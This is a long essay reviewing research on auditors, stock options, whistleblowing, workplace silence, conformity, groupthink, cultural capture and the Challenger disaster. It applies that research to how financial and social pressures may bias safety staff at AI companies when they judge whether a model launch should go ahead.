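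Their example runs over four years. In the first, an auditor allows an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and if she objected she would have to explain why she approved last year's version. In the third, she endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are hiding it together, though she never decided to be corrupt.

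The tester's case could follow the same pattern. The previous model left out forbidden steps in two trials of 200, and the company released it. The current model's six looks like a small increase on a rate the team has already accepted. If the company releases this model too, the next model's 12 will look like a doubling from a normal level, and nobody will have decided that 12 in 200 is safe. Comparing each model with the one before is a reasonable way to spot sudden changes but a poor way to notice slow drift.

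Safety work shares some of the features of auditing that help this process along. People are more willing to endorse someone else's slanted proposal than to write one themselves, and an auditor only has to say whether the client's accounts comply with the rules. A safety employee is in the same position when she signs a risk assessment that the launch team drafted. An auditor who angers a client also loses income and standing immediately, whereas a lawsuit may come years later or never. People who must choose between a sure loss now and a larger, uncertain loss later tend to risk the later one.

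Having to justify a judgment can make it worse. When people must answer to someone whose opinion they already know, they look for reasons to agree. They become more self-critical when they respect the audience's expertise, need its respect and cannot guess its view. A manager who is known to want a launch is therefore a poor audience for a safety judgment.

The 2006 article on moral seduction reports no new experiments, and its four-year sequence is an illustration. The theory is also hard to refute from company records, because it predicts that nobody will write an incriminating memo. Field studies give it mixed support. By 1999 the large accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profits from services other than auditing, such as consulting, so a firm that upset a client stood to lose much more than the audit fee. Some researchers found that high consulting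 fees biased audits, but others disputed this. Several studies found that audits get worse as the relationship with the client lengthens, which fits gradual accommodation.

Enron fits the theory only in part. Andersen's internal Professional Standards Group was a fair counterpart to a safety team because its job was to hold the firm's auditors to high standards. Andersen's top managers overruled the group's advice on the Enron account. The group evidently still saw the problem but lacked the power to enforce its judgment.

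### Stock options and whistleblowers

The closest field evidence on company stock concerns employees who might have reported accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies grant ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and whether the options keep employees quiet. They collected 784 shareholder class actions alleging misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The cases span 1,243 years of alleged violations, and the comparison group was every other company in a standard database on executive pay (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016).

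| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Never accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, during it, and an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused, during it, and no employee did | 2.44% |

Companies where nobody blew the whistle had granted 78 per cent more options than companies where somebody did. Their employees also held more options from earlier years, amounting to 6.14 per cent of the company's stock, compared with 3.47 per cent. The researchers argue that employees are more likely, on the margin, to go along with wrongdoing if they gain from it, and that managers use option grants to discourage whistleblowing.

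The table is weaker evidence of deliberate hush money than the 78 per cent suggests. During the misreporting, accused companies granted about 54 per cent more options than companies nobody accused, but nearly two-thirds of that gap existed before the misreporting began. Fortune (2017) puts the excess at 14 per cent, presumably after adjusting for other differences between the companies. A 14 per cent larger grant seems an unlikely way to buy a whole workforce's silence, when most employees know nothing about the accounts.

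Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues also describe it as circumstantial, because they couldn't observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent. Other explanations are possible. Young companies that are short of cash tend to pay in options, and may also be under more pressure to report growth. Very large companies usually grant options over a smaller fraction of their stock and have more employees who might talk, so size alone could link small grants to whistleblowing unless the analysis fully controls for it. The results also suggest that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock, so the culture, rather than the options, may have kept employees silent.

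Even employees of such companies who hold no options have a reason to keep quiet, because they could lose wages if the truth comes out. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (2019), a US Census Bureau working paper, combines census data with the regulator's enforcement actions and finds that employees of companies that committed fraud lose about 50 per cent of cumulative annual wages compared with a matched sample.

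Experiments can vary the stock and hold the company constant. In a working paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 participants what they would do about a fraud, and varied whether their stock options would vest soon and whether the options had any value. Participants whose options would vest soon were more willing to report when the options had value, which the researchers attributed to a wish to stop the damage at once. When vesting was far in the future, participants with valuable options were less willing to report than those with worthless ones. A recent hire at a successful AI company, with a valuable grant and years of vesting ahead, resembles the less willing group.

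These are only statements of intention. Half of the employees who held options also said that if they discovered the fraud, they would sell their stock given the chance. That may explain some of the willingness to report among people about to vest, since they could sell first. Anthropic's waiting period before sales would prevent this. Scheetz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in which people with stock they were free to sell were less willing to blow the whistle than people whose stock carried restrictions. So restricting sales may help a little, at least when employees would otherwise sell and say nothing.

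Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, used detailed pay records to study accounting employees, whose position is more like that of safety staff because their work is supposed to produce accurate reports. Companies that paid these employees relatively well tended to issue better financial reports, but reports tended to be worse where the pay was contingent rather than fixed. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. The study is correlational, and contingent pay includes bonuses as well as stock, but the results suggest that the form of pay matters separately from its amount. A safety researcher with a high salary and no stock would have both of the features associated with better reports, though few AI companies offer such a contract.

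### Drug company payments to doctors

There is far more data on doctors than on accountants, because US law makes drug companies publish their payments to doctors. DeJong and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, matched those payments to the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 doctors for four branded drugs. About 95 per cent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its rivals than doctors who had received none. The odds were 18 per cent higher for a cholesterol drug and more than double for an antidepressant.

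Doctors don't receive meals at random, though. Sales staff take food to doctors who already like the product, and those doctors are more likely to attend a lunch about it. This is why DeJong and colleagues call their result an association. But the pattern is very consistent. Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies. Every analysis linked payments to more prescribing in 30 of them, and some analyses did in the other six.

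If the link between drug-company meals and prescribing is partly causal, sums too small to tempt anyone can still shift professional judgment. Goodwill, familiarity and the sales talk that comes with the lunch would explain that better than doctors calculating their advantage. It would also mean that keeping stock grants small is not enough to make them harmless. But a tester can lose unvested shares, while a doctor who accepts a meal faces no penalty for ignoring the drug.

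Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note that doctors strenuously deny that gifts affect their clinical judgment. Self-interest may motivate that denial. Carnegie Mellon University describes research by George Loewenstein and his colleagues in which doctors judged conflict-of-interest policies more harshly when the policies applied to doctors. Financial planners showed the same bias about their own profession, and more strongly. Safety staff and the executives who set their pay are therefore probably poor judges of whether the staff's stock is a problem.

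### Do the findings carry over to AI companies?

None of these studies involved people who work at AI companies, where conditions could make the bias larger or smaller.

A financial stake should bias judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate in a simulated dispute where failure to agree led to a costly strike. Each side's idea of a fair settlement favored itself, and giving the negotiators background information about the dispute increased this bias. This complicates the argument that insiders judge well because they know more. An insider who remembers that last month's test had a bug knows something useful, but she can also use it to explain away a worrying result. Her knowledge probably still helps her overall, but it doesn't stop her from wanting a particular answer.

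Quick feedback also matters, because people who soon learn that they were wrong can adjust. The advisers who valued E-Settle got no correction before they bet, and their willingness to bet was unrelated to their accuracy. In safety work, someone who claims that a filter will resist attack finds out whether they were right within days of the launch, when thousands of users try to break it, but someone who judges that a model is unlikely to deceive its operators or help with a biological weapon may wait years for an answer or never get one. The bias should therefore be worst for rare and slow dangers, which include the most serious ones. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied the delay before feedback.

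Publication and outside replication counteract this bias. People become self-critical when they face an audience whose expertise they respect and whose views they can't predict, and a tester who expects strangers to rerun her test has such an audience. But this only protects against bias in work that outsiders can check. They can test the released model, usually after the decision to release it, but they can't test the version that a team chose to patch or check trials that nobody ran. No outside expert will ask about the six omissions if they stay in a spreadsheet.

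Fear should also make safety staff more careful than the advisers in the laboratory. The advisers lost nothing if E-Settle turned out to be worthless, whereas many safety staff think a bad enough mistake could kill them and their families. The role experiments even suggest that safety staff could be biased towards alarm. If people lean towards whatever side they have taken, a tester who sees herself as the public's representative should lean towards finding faults, and a team that earns its reputation by finding faults may find too many. Executives sometimes complain of this, and the evidence partly supports them.

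Fear of an AI catastrophe probably doesn't stop a financial stake from biasing safety staff. Fear also makes a reassuring result welcome, and people are good at finding reasons to believe what they want to believe. Personal exposure didn't help some mortgage bankers see clearly in the 2000s, when they bought houses for themselves near the top of the market. No single launch looks like the one that ends the world, so staff fear the technology in general while facing pressure to meet a particular launch deadline.

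The size of the stakes is the hardest part of these findings to apply to AI companies. No laboratory experiment has tested how a $10 million stake affects judgment. A stake that large might bias people more than $9 did, or it might be so conspicuous that they watch themselves more carefully. The studies of doctors' meals show that the effect needn't be proportional to the money. For a rough estimate, suppose that safety staff are as biased as the auditors were, and approve 29 per cent of doubtful cases where a neutral person would approve 21 per cent. A team that makes 20 such calls a year would then approve one or two that it should have stopped, though most of those would do no harm.

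### A direct test

Better evidence would come from comparing how staff at AI companies and similar outsiders judge risk. A simple survey would not be enough, because the two groups differ in what they know and in why they chose their jobs. The test would need to separate the effect of a stake in the company from the effect of expertise.

Researchers could test this by writing short case files, each with a test result like the six omissions, a description of the safeguards, and the conditions of use. Safety staff from several companies would read them, along with academics, evaluators at independent institutes and former staff who have sold their shares. The researchers would randomly label the model in each file with the name of the reader's own company, a rival's name or no name. Readers would estimate the chance that the fault is real, rate how serious it is, and say whether they would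 delay the launch. If Anthropic's staff are less worried about a fault when the model is labelled as Anthropic's than when it is labelled as OpenAI's, their knowledge of AI cannot explain the difference. Some files should describe faults that further trials have since confirmed or ruled out, so that the researchers can score accuracy as well as leniency.

The researchers would need about 460 independent judgments under each label to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap the size of the auditors'. Several companies together could supply that many if each person read multiple files.

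The labels alone would not separate the effect of stock from that of loyalty. To do that, the researchers could compare Anthropic employees hired for the same job a few months apart, whose grants may be worth very different amounts because of when they joined. If those with larger grants are consistently more lenient about Anthropic's models, but no more lenient about a rival's, the money is the likely cause. If leniency does not vary with the size of the grant, the company's name matters more than its stock, as it did for the advisers on a flat fee.

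Companies would have to let their staff take part in such a study, and those that agreed would probably be the least worried about what it would find. Volunteers who knew its purpose would also be on their guard, but the former Andersen auditors were too, and they still leaned towards the client.

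## Loyalty, friendship and silence at work

Suppose the tester reads her results without any bias. By Wednesday evening she believes the six omissions are serious, and the launch is on Friday. She still has to tell someone. Even if she owned no shares, she would have reasons to keep quiet, because a delay would hurt her friends on the launch team and a false alarm would hurt her reputation.

### What employees keep from their superiors

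Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. About half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Just over a quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, usually a specific task and seldom a wider organisational problem.

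Fifteen of the 40 had kept quiet about the poor performance of a boss or colleague, and 14 about problems in how the organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said that when its research had holes, "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects".

The interviewees gave several reasons each. The table shows what they expected to happen if they spoke.

| Expected result of speaking up | Employees who mentioned it (of 40) |
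|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 11 |
| No change, so no point in trying | 10 |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 8 |

With so few people, the order of the reasons means little. But only nine mentioned losing a job or a promotion, so much of this silence would probably continue even if companies changed how they pay. The social and career fears do overlap. Milliken and colleagues speculate that once coworkers see someone as a troublemaker, they read even her innocent questions as attempts to cause trouble. They think coworkers then leave her out of discussions and help her less, which hurts her work and eventually her career.

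The interviews can't show how often people stay silent rather than speak up, because the researchers asked for occasions when people had kept quiet. One such occasion in an average of four years on the job is not many. People may also prefer to say they kept quiet to spare a colleague rather than to get a promotion.

Safety staff have a rational basis for fearing that they will seem naive. Suppose a launch involves ten tests like the tester's, and the new model is no worse than the old one on any of them. Chance alone would still produce a rise as large as hers, from two omissions to six, on about one of the ten. A tester who raised every such result would bring a false alarm to almost every launch, and her colleagues would reasonably start to discount her. She therefore has a good reason to protect her credibility by waiting for a clearer case. But the same reason applies at the next launch,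 and if she always waits, she will never raise a concern.

Junior people have less credibility, and 13 of the 40 interviewees mentioned their own inexperience or low rank as a reason for silence. Elizabeth Morrison, one of the interviewers, later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. They found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

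### Reporting a friend

Whistleblowing means reporting someone's unethical conduct to a third party, such as an authority. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) propose in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that people decide whether to blow the whistle by weighing fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, against loyalty, which requires favouring one's own group. They tested this in five studies with online workers.

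In one study, 83 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report each of seven offences, ranging from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Average willingness was 5.3 if the offender was a stranger, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, which means this preference accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in willingness.

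To test for cause and effect, the researchers had another 142 people write short essays, half on why fairness matters more than loyalty and half on the reverse. The fairness group was then more willing to report offenders, scoring 4.98 to the loyalty group's 4.47. Most of that gap came from cases in which the offender was a friend or relative. The groups differed by almost a full point for relatives and hardly at all for strangers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays as a separate study, they found a smaller gap in the same direction.

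These answers concern imaginary crimes, but one study measured behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw sloppy work, supposedly by the previous participant. They could recommend barring that person from future studies. On a 7-point scale that combined this recommendation with a report of rule-breaking, the fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72.

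The tester's situation differs from these because she would be reporting a fault in a model and accusing nobody. Where a company treats such findings as routine, loyalty should hardly matter. It begins to matter when the finding implies that a friend did careless work, and matters more if she goes over her manager's head. People tend to turn on those who object. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review experiments in which the people who denigrated a dissenter were often those who had gone along with the questionable behaviour. In the tester's case, those would be the colleagues who had seen the same spreadsheet and said nothing.

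### Doing wrong for the company's sake

Loyalty to a company might also lead people to do wrong on its behalf, for example by lying to customers or shredding documents. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) tested this in two field studies in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* reports that identifying strongly with an employer, or taking its successes and failures as one's own, went with more wrongdoing only among employees who also believed strongly that they should repay good treatment. This surprised the researchers, who had expected identification alone to be enough.

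This belief in repayment might matter at AI companies. A tester whose employer has made her rich may feel that she owes it something. Unlike the fear of forfeiting shares, gratitude doesn't end when the shares vest, or even when she sells them. This is an inference, since Umphress and colleagues did not study stock.

Later research makes loyalty look less important. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, pooled 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between identification with an employer and wrongdoing on its behalf, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences between people. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), which also pooled earlier studies, compared two explanations: that people do wrong to help an employer they care about,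 and that they do it to help themselves. The average correlation with wrongdoing was 0.09 for traits and attitudes that fit the first explanation, such as identification, and 0.33 for self-interested ones.

So most people who cheat for their company seem to expect to gain from it, which supports those who worry more about pay than about loyalty. But this research concerns active wrongdoing, and someone who would never shred a document might still leave a finding in an appendix to spare a friend.

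### How much one ally helps

Milliken and colleagues found that silence is often collective. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. People in such a group can misjudge one another. Suppose five people on the launch team privately think the omissions are serious, and each would say so if one other person did. All five stay silent, and each takes that silence as a sign that the others aren't worried.

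The psychologist Solomon Asch measured how much a single ally helps a person resist group pressure. Asch (1952) describes groups of eight in which members said aloud which of three lines matched another in length. Seven of the eight were working for him, and on certain trials they all gave the same plainly wrong answer. The eighth, the only real participant, went along with them about a third of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that when one other member gave the right answer, the real participants made only about a quarter as many errors.

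Errors also depended on what the ally did next. In one version he began agreeing with the majority after six trials, and errors went back up to about a third, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016). In another he left the room, saying he had an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less. Doubters may therefore keep some support when a colleague objects and then resigns, but none when the colleague gives way instead.

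Unlike Asch's participants, the tester can't see the right answer directly, because six omissions in 200 trials are ambiguous. When the evidence is ambiguous, the calm of competent colleagues is evidence that nothing is wrong, but only if they have looked at the result and would speak up if it worried them.

### Why these ties may be strong at AI companies

Colleagues at an AI company often share a mission and a social circle. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The funders and staff of outside safety groups, and the people who criticise the companies, come largely from the same circles. A tester may have a former supervisor who now makes grants and a housemate who works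 on the model she is testing.

How much such ties matter is partly a guess, since nobody seems to have surveyed safety staff about their hours, housemates or friends. Long hours should strengthen them, because someone who spends her evenings with the launch team for three months sees less of everyone else. The small job market should also matter. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and people move between them, as Jacob Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. A reputation for being difficult could follow a tester to her next employer, or to an outside safety group that hires from the same circle. (Scarce specialists also have bargaining power, but a junior tester is easier to replace.)

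Secrecy may have a stronger effect than any of these. Most people with a worry at work can describe it to a friend who has no stake in the matter and ask whether they are overreacting. A tester who has promised confidentiality can't show her results to a friend at another company. She can consult only her colleagues, who own the same stock and like the same people, so an ally like the one in Asch's experiments would have to come from among them.

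A shared mission also supplies a reason for silence that a tyre factory could not. If she believes that her company is more careful than its rivals, then a delay that lets a rival launch first looks like a harm to the public as well as to her friends. (How staff come to hold that belief is a separate matter.)

Ties to people outside the company, by contrast, can push staff to speak up. In the run-up to Anthropic's listing, prominent figures in the safety community openly broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An employee whose friends hold that view risks losing their respect by keeping quiet.

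### When loyalty leads people to object

Loyalty can make a person more likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that loyal members of a failing organisation try to change it before they leave, though Milliken and colleagues note later research in which dissatisfied employees often stayed silent. Whistleblowers may also believe that reporting a problem protects their employer. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as "larger loyalty", or loyalty to society as a whole. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) treat the decision as a choice between loyalties and argue that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may remove some of the psychological barriers to reporting.

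Identifying with a company can also restrain people from wrongdoing. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, studied wrongdoing that helps a supervisor, sometimes at the organisation's expense. They surveyed 578 people and found support for the idea that employees who identify with their organisation are less willing to do this because they feel an obligation to it. A tester who cares about her company's stated mission may likewise resist a manager who only wants to meet a deadline.

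Friendship also makes it easier to be heard. On Wednesday night, the tester can show the six cases to a friend on the launch team and ask him to help her run more trials. He knows that she isn't trying to embarrass him, and she can admit that the cases may be noise. A stranger with the same spreadsheet might get a more defensive answer. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which employees' willingness to raise a concern depended on how approachable their boss seemed and how well they got on with senior management. Friendships probably help most with early, informal questions, before anyone has committed to an answer, and may help least once the launch team has refused and the tester has to take the concern to their superiors.

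### Should researchers inside the companies speak publicly?

Some safety researchers at AI companies believe that the race to build more capable AI is reckless, and that it would be better if every company halted, including their own. Others in the field want them to say so in every interview, if only in passing. They argue that listeners otherwise hear cheerful experts and conclude that the scientists have the danger under control. Some elected officials have reportedly taken the companies' failure to ask for a halt as a sign that their people don't believe the warnings. The companies also point to safety research as a reason the work can continue, so a researcher who stays and keeps quiet seems to approve. Those who want researchers to speak up think that even a dozen respected people at one company could make the opinion normal there and easier for its executives to express.

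Those who prefer to keep quiet mostly fear losing influence rather than their jobs, since firing a safety researcher for an opinion would create a martyr. Communications departments decide who may speak to journalists and often insist on editing podcasts, and someone who causes an embarrassing headline may not get permission again. Those who keep quiet say a few more voices would add little to the warnings of famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. They worry that senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, and listen less when they ask for a safer training method or a delay. They think an internal memo would reach the people who make those decisions at less risk. They also regard limits on talking to the press as normal for a large company, and as poor evidence of how it will treat a dangerous model.

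The fear of a label is wider here, because the researcher worries about her colleagues' standing as well as her own. It can also persist after any real danger has passed. One researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalls being afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. In hindsight, they could often find nothing concrete to fear. They came to think that most people at these companies watch what others say and few act on their own beliefs, so private persuasion leaves the taboo against speaking out in place. Defenders of private influence respond that the public mood on AI changed after ChatGPT because people could see what it did, which is a reason to work on evidence.

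Whether a safety researcher should speak publicly may depend on how well known she is. Even some who want public statements think a little-known researcher does more good by arguing openly inside the company. The case for public silence is weaker for a well-known researcher, because the public listens to her. Speaking out may also be easier for people who do it together, because each of them has allies. Employees of the AI companies published an open letter in 2026, and key Anthropic staff publicly endorsed Coxon's general warning after he resigned.

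Private influence leaves no public trace, so it is hard to check the claim that it achieves more than speaking publicly. The claim may be true, but it needs some evidence because it is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep her job and her friends. A researcher who relies on it could write down, before each launch, what she asked for and what she expected to happen. After a year she could check how often managers had acted on her advice.

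## How staff come to share the company's outlook

Suppose the tester has worked at the company for two years. When she joined, six hidden omissions in 200 trials would have alarmed her, but now the same result doesn't worry her. She sincerely thinks the model is safe enough, and she isn't protecting her shares or sparing her friends. The company may have changed how she sees such results, or she may have learned something that justifies her calm, and either would feel the same to her.

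### Cultural capture

Bank regulators went through a similar change before the financial crisis of 2007–09. For most of two decades, US agencies gave the banks much of what they wanted, without much bribery. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that identity, status and relationships led officials to see the banks' interests as the public's.

Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more, even when the group is arbitrary. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Many financial regulators later took jobs in the industry and could easily see bankers as part of their own group. In 2010 an executive at a large financial institution introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new consumer protection agency. The person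 replied, "No, I'm one of you," but turned out to work for the institution's regulator, which kept staff on site.

Safety staff probably feel this pull more strongly, since they are members of the company. But a tester also belongs to the wider field of AI safety, and how she interprets six omissions may depend on which group she has in mind. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. Many safety staff resemble those recruits, so they may resist the company's outlook longer than the bank regulators resisted the banks' outlook.

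Status affects beliefs because people copy those they admire, especially on questions they can't easily settle themselves. Kwak cites a culture in which great turtle hunters have extra influence over public affairs, though their hunting skill is unrelated to politics. Bankers had status from their wealth and glamour, and from the Nobel laureates who backed their theories. At an AI company, the most admired people are often those who train the most capable models. Colleagues may defer to them on whether a model is safe, though judging safety takes a different skill.

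Relationships change what people think as well as what they are willing to say. After a friendly meeting with US Treasury officials, the blogger Steve Waldman wrote that he had left with more sympathy for them and had "been corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit he received was cookies. Industry also gets far more meetings with officials than other groups do. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator guessed that over 90 per cent of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Similarly, a safety tester at an AI company talks to the launch team every day and seldom meets anyone the model might harm.

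Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble people in the industry and know many of them, where the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and where the questions are technically complex. AI companies meet all of these conditions. When the evidence does not settle a question, people rely on the views of those they trust.

An official who sides with an industry for money would accept a better offer from its opponents, but no offer will change the mind of someone who has absorbed the industry's ideas, because she can't easily trace where they came from.

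### Why denial spreads

Kwak describes one person drifting towards the views of the people around her. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, explains how a whole group can refuse to accept bad news that every member has seen. In his mathematical model, this happens even though nobody lies, applies pressure or knows more than anyone else.

A group works on a joint project, and everyone receives the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person either faces it or denies it, which can mean explaining it away or not thinking about it. Each then decides whether to carry on working. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. The final payoff depends on their own work and on everyone else's. Denial therefore lets people feel hopeful while they wait, but it also leads them to carry on with work that should stop.

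Two colleagues are building one system. Each colleague's work creates 10 units of value if the system is sound and does 8 units of damage if it is unsound, and they share gains and losses equally. Continuing takes each of them 1 unit of effort, and they also feel hope or dread worth 0.4 times the payoff they expect. The news is good 99 times in 100, but this time it is bad. The table shows what one colleague, Ana, ends up with.

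| | Her colleague faces the news and stops | Her colleague denies it and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana faces the news and stops | 0 | −5.6 |
| Ana denies it and carries on | −1 | −5.07 |

If Ana and her colleague both stop, nothing happens and she gets 0. If she carries on alone, she loses 1 in effort and 4 as her half of the damage, but gains 4 from hoping for a payoff of 10 while she waits. Her total is then −1, so she is better off facing the news.

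If her colleague carries on, Ana will lose 4 through his work whatever she does. Facing the news adds 1.6 of dread, for a total of −5.6. If she denies the news too, she loses 1 to the effort and another 8 from the outcome, but gains about 3.93 from hope. (The gain is slightly less than 4 because someone who habitually ignores bad news can't fully trust her own optimism.) Her total is −5.07, so denial is now the better choice.

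The same holds for her colleague, so the two can settle into either both facing the news or both denying it. If both deny it, each is about 5 units worse off, but neither gains by being the only one to face it.

The central condition is that the colleague's denial makes bad news worse for Ana. If the system is unsound, his work on it harms her, so the truth is more painful and she has more reason to avoid it. If his work still did some good when the news was bad, his optimism would make the truth less painful for her to face. Bénabou calls the useful kind of shared optimism group morale and gives team sports as an example.

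For both settled outcomes to be possible, the harm must also be large enough:

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

Here q is the chance of good news, H and L are the values of the work after good and bad news, and a is the share of Ana's payoff that comes from her own work. The left side measures the ordinary temptation to believe good news, and the right side is the loss that other people's denial causes her. In the example, the left side is 0.01 × 18 = 0.18 and the right side is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the condition holds easily. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible only if the weight on hope is between about 0.36 and 0.5. People who put less weight on hope face the news whatever their colleagues do.

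A tester who expects the launch to go ahead regardless gets only dread from noticing the danger, like Ana when her colleague carries on. But in the model, nobody who faces the news can persuade anyone else to stop. A tester whose finding could halt the launch has a much better reason to face it, so the model best describes the staff with the least influence.

Very bad news can also stop denial from spreading. If each person's work on an unsound system did 12 units of damage instead of 8, Ana would get −8.4 by facing the news and about −9.1 by denying it, so she would no longer join in the denial. This is somewhat reassuring for safety staff, whose job is to think about the worst outcomes. But Bénabou also shows that when members' outcomes depend closely enough on one another, worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

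When he wrote, no formal study had tested this kind of thinking across a whole firm, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries. Enron's employees, for example, held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold it, though they could have at nearly any point.

### What mortgage staff did with their own money

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had known that house prices would collapse, as many people assumed after the crash. It looked at the bankers' own houses, because someone who expected a crash would sell, or at least put off buying a second home.

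"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" (2014) compared 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securities, mostly drawn from the attendance list of the industry's 2006 conference, with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. It used public records to track the homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

The mortgage staff did not sell early. In 2005 about 2 in 100 of the homeowners among them sold a home without replacing it, compared with 4 in 100 of the analysts and 6 in 100 of the lawyers. That year the mortgage staff also made 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap in purchases with the analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers could be. In Southern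 California, where the bubble was larger, the adjusted gap with the analysts was about four times as wide as in New York, though that figure is based on only 52 people. Over the whole period the mortgage staff did worse on their homes than either comparison group.

Large bonuses could explain some of the buying. The average income of mortgage staff who bought homes rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But the analysts' incomes rose too, and the mortgage staff did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes. They also sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom in 2007–09, which suggests that they had expected the bonuses to last.

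Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the staff's other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. The staff's homes were not the subprime properties behind the worst securities, and a sensible person with all the available information might still have missed the bubble. Even so, the results don't fit well with the idea that these insiders knew about the bubble and kept quiet. Most seem to have believed in the market they were selling, and their expertise did not prevent the mistake. The study can't show why they believed in it, since bad incentives can distort beliefs as well as behaviour.

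The parallel with AI is imperfect, because many safety staff are more alarmed about their industry than the public is. Researchers also could not easily repeat the test on them, because people who expect an AI catastrophe have nothing they could sell to protect themselves, as people who expected a housing crash could sell their homes.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Engineers can also come to accept a danger even when they examine it carefully every time. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven of its crew. Its boosters relied on rubber seals called O-rings to hold back hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold could weaken the seals and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

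Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, explains NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as a result of the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation come to accept as normal what outsiders would see as a clear breach of its standards. She had expected to find what she called "amoral, calculating managers" in the archives. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding and consistently followed it. She therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake and not as misconduct.

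For years, shuttle flights showed signs of danger in the joints that the O-rings sealed. Each time, NASA officially acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and flew again. Reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, and between 1977 and 1986 a cautious standard became a very risky one without anyone deciding to lower it. The engineers' fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who objected in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough data to persuade managers. A cautious agency would have required proof that it was safe.

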